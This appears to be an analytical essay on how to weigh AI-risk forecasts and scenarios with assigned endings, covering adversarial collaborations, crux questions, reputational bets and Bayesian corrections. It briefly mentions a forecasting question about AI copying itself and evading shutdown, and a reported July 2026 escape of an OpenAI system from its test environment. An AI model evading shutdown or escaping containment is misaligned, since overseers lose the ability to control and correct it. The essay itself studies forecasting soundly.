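Kahneman and Hertwig could test their predictions with experiments, but nobody can test predictions about human extinction that way. The Forecasting Research Institute instead ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which people with different views tried to persuade each other. The participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and they were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

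Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not taken in the arguments. The institute therefore organised a smaller, more intensive exchange in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers expected to give more than 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

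Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics first read the case for concern. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views. Moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative.

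| Group | Median hours | Median forecast, start and end | Mean forecast, start and end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% → 0.12% | 0.54% → 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% → 20% | 28.4% → 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8 percent in log-odds, from 5.81 to 5.34. The concerned group's median moved by 0.29 in log-odds, about the same as the gap that opened between debaters on opposite sides after 15 minutes of preparation. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other group.

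Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited policymakers' response as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason.

### Questions meant to change minds

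The institute also asked the groups to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250. The participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

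| Possible event by 2030 | Chance that it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.0% |
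| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4 percent a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the first question to narrow the disagreement most. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of that would come from a negative answer, which would make the concerned participants a little less worried. A positive answer would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely.

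The sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much without contradicting themselves. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no).

Suppose the present estimate is 0.1 percent and a yes would raise it to 1 percent. The chance of a yes can then be at most 10 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already the full 0.1 percent. Anyone who thought a yes was more likely than 10 percent should already have raised their estimate.

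Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but a change of mind by the safety researchers would leave the median sceptic's forecast unchanged. Most of them probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason, and were not planning to copy their peers.

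### Why the groups barely converged

Rosenberg and colleagues say that misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right, and a reader of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, noticed that the sceptics' account of that group's position left out this significant point.

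Both groups were multiplying chances along a chain of events. The sceptics thought extinction was unlikely because it needed a long series of failures, while the concerned group thought survival was unlikely because it needed a long series of successes. The choice of which outcome to break into steps can determine the estimate, as with the multiple-stage fallacy, and more hours of discussion won't settle that choice.

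The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought the usual pace of change was a poor guide to a new technology, and pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of many others. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The OpenAI system's escape from its test environment in July 2026 partly meets that request, and repeating the survey could show whether it changed their estimates.

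Another reader of the summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the concerned group's use of long arguments doesn't show that it is especially fond of them. A third reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that the result should still worry the concerned side, because a long argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record probably isn't good enough. This reader also thought the incentives were unequal, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake.

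The third reader's argument depends on superforecasters being better judges of this subject, and the evidence since then doesn't support that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Sincere opponents can therefore be wrong in the same direction, and a reader can't assume that the truth lies between their estimates.

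### Common ground between AI 2027 and its critics

The AI 2027 team has also worked with some of its best-known critics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as AI 2027, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor and Eli Lifland of the AI 2027 team met that May in a *Live Debate* announced by MacKenzie. In July, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none.

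In November 2025 they published the result in the magazine Asterisk as a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues). Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The essay lists 11 points of agreement.

Both sides want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous. They also want AI products to spread gradually through the economy. These proposals don't depend on whose forecast is right, so they are useful to a government that can't tell which forecast to believe.

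The two sides agree less on forecasts. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would have failed in such a world, which is the kind of admission adversarial collaboration is supposed to produce. But the two sides disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. The AI 2027 authors think it will more likely than not arrive within the decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

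Some of the shared predictions are also too loose to test. Both sides thought it "possible" that AI would match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They also made a firmer prediction, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but this has already proved wrong, at least in computer science. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem.

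After stating their common ground, the authors planned to develop a test, using measurements that would show early on which of the two futures was arriving.

### Betting reputations

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought make "Bayesian reputational bets". Before an event, each school would state how probable its view makes the event and how much the outcome should change its confidence in that view. A public "Lakatosian scorecard" would encourage the schools to honour their bets. The scorecard is named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who asked whether a research programme keeps predicting new facts or only explains away its failures.

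The medians on the METR question illustrate such a bet. The concerned group gave the finding a 25 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 1 percent, so a positive result would be 25 times as probable on the concerned group's view. A bystander who began with even odds on which group understood AI better would then give the concerned group a 96 percent chance of being that group. A negative result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, and would lower that chance from 50 to 43 percent. The sceptics therefore risk much more credibility on this question than the concerned group does. A fair contest would also need questions on which the concerned group takes the bigger risk.

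The proposal comes from a study in which Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as though certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The terms should be fixed early because a school that can choose its near misses afterwards can improve its record without forecasting any better.

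Reputational bets also require forecasters to give up their anonymity. The institute used aliases for the participants in its report on its AI collaboration, and an anonymous forecaster has no public reputation to lose. The joint essay's writers used their own names, and Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their view into a book. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Such people have more to lose from a bet, but also more reason to avoid one they might lose.

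### What opponents can still learn without agreeing

None of these exercises shows that adversarial collaboration makes a long-range estimate more accurate. The institute's AI study had only 22 participants, chosen for their extreme views and willingness to cooperate. People with estimates between 1 and 10 percent were mostly absent, so the two medians don't describe expert opinion as a whole. A reader can't simply average the medians either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, but averaging in log-odds gives about 1.7 percent.

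The conditional forecasts are even less reliable. Given ten minutes to consider two AI disasters before 2030 with rising death tolls, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 percent for the chance of a later existential catastrophe. After about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17 percent, which was below their starting estimate. They may have thought at first about how dangerous the AI must be, and later about how strongly governments would respond.

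Opponents may also agree on a test only because it threatens neither side's position. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, notes that a test for which every theory has a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. With AI, the main question also doesn't resolve until 2100, when few of the participants will be alive to concede. Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, but a group that predicts those well may still be wrong about the rest of the century.

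Still, the lack of convergence doesn't show that the AI collaboration failed. The participants exchanged arguments but got little new evidence about the future, so there was no particular reason for their estimates to converge. If the true chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, a sceptic who moved to 5 percent out of politeness would have become less accurate. If the true chance is 25 percent, a concerned participant who came down to 5 percent would also have become less accurate.

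The exchange also showed that the two groups disagreed less than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

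## How much should a reader discount the result?

Most published scenarios don't include an opponent's estimate, so readers have to correct for one-sided selection and drift themselves. Experiments since the 1960s suggest that people who know that a conclusion was assigned, or know about an adviser's interests, make some allowance for it but usually too little.

### Readers who knew about the assignment

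Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought. Some students learned that the writer had been free to pick a side, and others learned that the side had been assigned in the exam question. They answered on a scale from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly for him.

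When the writer could choose a side, students rated the pro-Castro writer 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer 17.4, a gap of 42 points. When the question assigned a side, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9, a gap of 21. Knowing about the assignment halved the gap, but there should have been no gap if any student would have written the assigned side.

Perhaps the students doubted that the exam had left the writer no choice. Jones and Harris presented the essay to other students as the opening statement in a college debate, where people often defend views they don't hold. The assignment reduced the gap from 35 points to 18, again by about half, although readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech agreed that the debater had very little choice. Having some students first write an assigned speech themselves made no consistent difference to their estimates. In a third experiment, about racial segregation,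 the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments, and listeners still attributed the assigned view to the speaker. Other researchers replicated the effect for more than 30 years, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*.

Readers disagreed most about writers who had been told to defend Castro. Some took the essay almost at face value despite the assignment, while others gave it almost no weight. In the debate version, readers who had not written a speech themselves tended to assume the writer's views were close to their own, though there were only seven such readers. Readers of a scenario might similarly be more likely to remember that the ending was assigned when they dislike it.

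It isn't always a mistake to infer a belief from an assigned essay. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, shows that such an essay reveals nothing about its writer's views only if two conditions hold. The organiser must have assigned the side without regard to the writer's views, and the instruction must have been equally compelling for supporters and opponents. Jennings models the second condition on a scale where negative numbers are views against something and positive numbers are views for it. A writer with attitude a, asked to express position p, produces on average an essay at

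a(1 − s) + ps,

where s is the strength of the instruction, from 0 to 1. Suppose a teacher asks for an essay at +2 and s is 0.5. An opponent at −2 will on average write a neutral essay, at 0, while a supporter at +2 will write one at +2. A strongly favourable essay would then be a good sign that the writer is a supporter. If s is 1, both write the same essay and the reader learns nothing about either.

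Jennings found that people's estimates were broadly consistent with their own assumptions, so the error probably lies in the assumptions. People may overestimate how hard it is to argue well against their own opinion. Professional scenario writers are presumably close to s = 1, since the same team could write both endings of AI 2027. The quality of their story is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. However, the condition about the organiser often fails, because organisers may recruit people who already lean towards the assigned ending.

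### Advice from someone with a stake in the answer

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount advice enough when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about a metre away. Advisers who had examined each jar closely suggested a value to them. The experimenters paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accurate estimates, and a note in bold type under the advice told the estimators so. They paid the other advisers for high estimates, and only some of the estimators they advised saw a note disclosing this.

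| What the experimenters paid advisers for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict distrusted the advice. Their estimates were about $4 further from their advisers' figures than those of estimators with unbiased advisers. But the advice they received was almost $8 higher than the unbiased advice. Advisers' interest in high estimates raised their advice by almost $4 without disclosure, and disclosure added another $4. Advisers may have wanted to make up for the discount they expected, or felt that it was fair to mislead people who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both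 motives again.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation, with 261 people and real house prices, produced the same exaggeration. Unbiased advisers suggested an average of about $204,500. Advisers with an undisclosed interest in high estimates suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it by hand suggested $255,000.

Knowing the direction of the bias may not help either. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to questions such as the size of the US population, and warned some of them that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers too high or too low. The students' answers followed the suggested numbers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

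Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments found disclosure useful, but argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Scenario writers mostly believe the facts they report, so their readers lack the obvious signs of lying that seem to make disclosure effective.

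### A scenario that may have moved the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, US unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives the thesis the story had to support, that optimists could be right about AI and that this could be bad for investors.

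On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1 percent. DoorDash and American Express, both of which appear in the memo, fell by more than 6.5 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thought the memo might have contributed even though it brought no new facts, but he warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. President Trump had also announced higher tariffs over the same weekend, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) also says only that the memo may have been a partial cause.

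Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors may not have overreacted. Suppose the index would lose 38 percent if the story came true and would otherwise keep its value. A 1 percent fall then corresponds to a rise in the story's probability of

0.01 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

That would be too much for investors who had already considered the possibility, but it could be reasonable for those who hadn't. We can't tell from the fall in prices which group was selling.

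Readers could learn more about the authors' beliefs from other sources. A summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast interview with Citrini's founder, gives the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 percent. Oninvest reports that Citrini's portfolio was not built for such a crisis and still included Nvidia and Alphabet. The firm had not bet against DoorDash or American Express.

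### How much is a finished story worth as evidence?

The events in a scenario have not happened, so they can't be evidence that it will come true. The reader has observed only that a team with a given brief produced this story. That observation should count for less the more easily the team could have done the same for a false conclusion.

Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 10 percent chance of being true. The team can write a plausible story for it 95 percent of the time if it is true and 85 percent of the time if it is false. After a success, the reader's probability is

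(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.85) = 0.095 / 0.860 ≈ 11 percent.

After a failure it is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.005 / 0.140 ≈ 4 percent.

As in the earlier example about scenario scrutiny, failure is the stronger evidence, in this case because it is three times as likely if the conclusion is false as if it is true.

A stricter standard can make success more informative. Suppose outside reviewers pass 60 percent of finished stories with true conclusions but only 20 percent of those with false ones. A pass then raises the reader's probability that the conclusion is true from 10 to 25 percent.

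| What the reader learns | Chance of success if the conclusion is true | Chance of success if it is false | Reader's probability after success | Reader's probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the team could write a plausible story | 95% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Whether the story passed a strict outside review | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |

Passing the review raises the reader's estimate by 1.10 in log-odds and failing lowers it by 0.69, so a pass is more informative here. These percentages are invented, and real reviewers would have to show that they can match them. If they judge only how coherent the story is, they will probably pass a skilled team's false conclusions almost as often as its true ones. They can do better by checking the story's claims against information the team did not choose, such as how long it takes to build a chip factory.

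The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a single team succeeds 80 percent of the time with a true conclusion and 40 percent of the time with a false one. Its success would raise a 10 percent estimate to 18 percent. Now suppose a sponsor hires five such teams and publishes one successful story. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds with a false conclusion is

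1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 92 percent,

compared with almost 100 percent for a true one. The published story now raises the reader's estimate only to about 11 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the other four teams will give the story too much weight.

One scenario can be enough to show that an outcome is possible. A single sound route to the outcome disproves the claim that none exists, and RAND's researchers set out to test their own hypothesis about extinction this way. If every step of the route is possible, it doesn't matter how many teams tried or what they wanted to find. A team's failure to find a route is weaker evidence, because the team may have missed one. Showing that an outcome is possible also gives the reader no reason to put its chance at 30 percent rather than 1 percent.

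### Learning from what the authors left out

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky also describes a "clever arguer" who works for the owner of a sealed box and tries to persuade buyers that it contains a diamond. The arguer tells no lies but mentions only signs that the diamond is there. In a follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky explains that a buyer should account for how the arguer chose the signs. If the arguer would have mentioned any favourable sign, failure to mention a common one is evidence that the box is empty.

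In the earlier bridge example, a trusting reader who started at even odds saw only the engineer's four facts pointing to delay and put the chance of delay at 94 percent. A better-informed reader knows that she examined ten facts and would have used any that pointed to delay. This reader can infer that the other six pointed the other way and reach the engineer's own estimate of 20 percent without seeing them.

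If she examined n facts and reported k, the reader should multiply the odds by

2<sup>k</sup> × (1/2)<sup>n−k</sup> = 2<sup>2k−n</sup>.

When a story reports four facts, the right estimate is 80 percent if its author examined six facts in all, 50 percent if she examined eight, and 6 percent if she examined twelve. The same story can therefore support very different estimates, so a scenario team could help its readers by publishing the list of facts it considered.

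When authors don't publish such a list, readers can look for facts that any supporter of the conclusion would have wanted to use. For a story about collapsing demand for programmers, job advertisements are an obvious place to look. Lichtenberg reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities checked them in a reply to Citrini and found that advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year. Flight's reply was also one-sided, so readers should ask what it left out too.

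Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), an economic theory paper, describes conditions under which this kind of suspicion leads to full disclosure. Suppose sellers know the quality of their cars, which are graded from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common. They may keep the grade secret but can't lie about it. If buyers assume that an unlabelled car is average, at 5.5, sellers of grades 6 to 10 will do better by revealing the grade. Buyers then know that the remaining cars average 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only sellers of grade 1 have nothing to gain from a label, so buyers can assume that any unlabelled car is grade 1.

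Readers of a scenario can rarely infer as much from silence as the buyers in Milgrom's market can. Those buyers know that the seller has the information, and they can verify any claim the seller makes. A scenario team may never have estimated a probability, and if it publishes one, nobody can check whether it matches what the team privately believes. A team may also omit probabilities on principle, as the UK Government Office for Science does. An omission is more suspicious when the team normally publishes its odds.

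### Correcting a reported probability for drift

When the authors report a probability, drift may have distorted it, so readers need a different correction. Readers who adopt that figure shouldn't raise it further because the story is persuasive, since the authors already knew the story when they gave it.

If there is only one team, the reader has to guess how far its estimate drifted. The debating tournaments suggest a shift of about 0.2 in log-odds for one side. Subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds of a reported 30 percent gives 26 percent, and subtracting 0.5 gives 21 percent.

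A second team with the opposite brief makes the correction less of a guess. Suppose the team assigned to argue for an outcome reports 30 percent and the team assigned to argue against it reports 10 percent. In log-odds these are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Their average is −1.52, which converts back to

1 / (1 + e<sup>1.52</sup>) ≈ 18 percent.

This average removes the drift exactly if the teams would have agreed without their briefs and each drifted equally far towards its side. In the debating study, neutral judges' factual beliefs lay roughly midway between the two sides, which gives some support to the assumption of equal drift. But people may drift less when assigned an outrageous conclusion than when assigned a respectable one. The corrected estimate is about 15 percent if the team arguing for the outcome drifted twice as far as the opposing team, and about 21 percent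 if the opposing team drifted twice as far.

Both teams may also drift in the same direction. A month of thinking about an engineered pandemic could make it seem more likely to everyone involved, including those looking for reasons why it won't happen. If that raised both estimates by 0.5, the right answer would be about 12 percent, and the gap between the teams would not reveal the error. An organiser could detect this only with a third group that had no assigned conclusion, or with estimates recorded before the exercise.

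Averaging also wastes information when the teams have learned different things. Suppose two teams start at 10 percent and each finds a separate, sound reason to double the odds. Both report 18 percent, so their average is 18 percent. Somebody who knew both reasons should double the odds twice and reach 31 percent. The teams therefore need to exchange facts before giving their final estimates.

Finally, teams that know the organiser will average their answers have a reason to exaggerate, like the advisers in the coin-jar experiment. If the team arguing for the outcome reports 50 percent instead of 30, the average rises from 18 to 25 percent. The organiser can reduce this temptation by collecting each member's estimate privately and, if the question will resolve soon enough, rewarding accuracy.

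### Checks on a published scenario

Drift is easier to check if the organiser recorded the participants' estimates before telling them which ending they would have to defend. Suppose a team puts an outcome at 12 percent before the brief and 20 percent afterwards, a shift of 0.61 in log-odds. Some of that shift may come from facts the team learned during the exercise. To estimate how much, the organiser can give those facts to comparable people who also started at 12 percent but had no brief. If they move to 15 percent, the facts account for 0.26 of the shift, and the remaining 0.35 is probably drift.

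An organiser can also give the opposite brief to a second team with the same time, information and skills. This gives readers a second estimate for the average and shows whether the method can make any conclusion look plausible. If reviewers rate both stories equally plausible, one team's success is very weak evidence for its conclusion. For a war game, the reachability check described earlier is a weaker version of this test. It shows whether the permitted moves and rulings could have led to the other ending.

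Readers can also check a story on their own by counting the assumptions its authors would have thought unlikely before the brief. A story that needs three independent events, each with a 20 percent chance, has at most a 0.8 percent chance of happening as written, while a story that needs only one such event has at most a 20 percent chance. The count should include only unlikely events, because a critic who counts every step can make any story look improbable, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Readers should apply the same rule to stories they agree with.

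Readers can learn more from how far the authors had to depart from the future they expected. The AI Futures Project proposes this comparison for modest policies that make a difference only in certain futures, but it works for any assigned ending. The authors first write a page or so on what they would predict without an assigned ending. They then write the assigned story, list each departure from that page, and state how likely each one seemed to them beforehand.

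Suppose the authors expected treaty talks in the late 2030s and thought the leading AI company would keep racing until then. If their story has talks in 2029 and a voluntary pause by the company, the ending depends on two large departures from what they expected, and readers can judge both for themselves. If the story departs from their expectations in only one small detail, the assigned ending was close to what they already believed, so it gave them little reason to distort their estimates.

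Authors should measure the bending against what they expect people to do, which may not be what serves those people best. The AI Futures Project asks writers to check whether every actor in a scenario is following its incentives. A commenter on its post objected that this test fails for leaders who act out of ego or on a whim. An American president might realistically damage the country's interests over a personal insult, and a story where every government behaves sensibly may need more bending.

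Readers can also forecast the ending again after each stage of the scenario. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an event where participants each wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then asked when they would expect superintelligence if another person's scenario had come true up to a given stage, and how likely a good future and humanity losing control would be.

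An invented story about a treaty to slow AI shows how a reader could use such forecasts.

| What has happened so far | Reader's chance that a lasting treaty follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Stage 1: a serious accident with an AI system | 8% |
| Stage 2: the public demands regulation | 10% |
| Stage 3: both governments admit foreign inspectors | 45% |
| Stage 4: a joint pause lasts a year | 70% |

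Most of the increase comes at stage 3, so the reader should examine the arrival of the inspectors most closely. The figures also limit how likely that stage can be. The chance of a treaty after stage 2 includes the chance of reaching it through stage 3, so

P(stage 3 after stage 2) ≤ 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22 percent.

If the story makes inspections seem more likely than that, the reader has to reject the story's account or revise one of the forecasts. By the same reasoning, the probability of all four stages together is at most 0.05/0.70, or about 7 percent. If the authors think inspections are 60 percent likely, that is their main disagreement with the reader.

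Forecasting stage by stage takes time, and nobody has shown that it makes estimates more accurate. Participants in the workshop generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. A student group later ran a modified version without the stage-by-stage estimates, and its organisers thought this was an improvement. But those participants were writing open forecasts to clarify their own views. The estimates are more useful to readers of a story with an assigned ending, because they show which stage the authors most needed to make plausible.

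### Discounting too much

The coin-jar experiment also shows that discounting biased advice can make an estimate worse, because correcting for the bias recovers the adviser's honest opinion, which may itself be wrong. The jars contained $18.16 on average, but people tended to underestimate them. Unbiased advisers suggested values $1.68 too low, while advisers with an undisclosed interest suggested values $2.00 too high. As Cain points out, an estimator who took several dollars off the biased advice could easily have moved away from the truth.

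The same could happen with AI scenarios. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did. A team assigned in 2022 to argue for rapid progress might have drifted towards the truth. In that case, readers who removed the drift would have recovered the team's honest opinion but ended up with a worse forecast.

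Readers can also mistake weak evidence for evidence against a conclusion. In the earlier example, a plausible story raised the reader's estimate only from 10 to 11 percent. The reader has no reason to go below 10 percent just because the conclusion was assigned, as long as the team was at least as likely to produce a plausible story for a true conclusion as for a false one. A lower estimate would make sense if a skilled team had worked hard and produced a weak story, because that is closer to a failure.

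Another mistake is to make the same correction twice. AI 2040 tells a hopeful story and separately gives its central plan no more than a 15 percent chance. A reader may suspect some drift in that figure, but shouldn't reduce it further just because the story is hopeful.

Readers who are too suspicious can also penalise honest teams. In Jones and Harris's study, some debaters were told to attack Castro but gave a balanced speech. Students rated them about as favourable to Castro (40.5) as debaters who had praised him on instruction (41.3). A scenario team that admits the weak points in its story may likewise seem to secretly reject the ending. If readers hold that against the team, the next team will have a reason to leave the weak points out.
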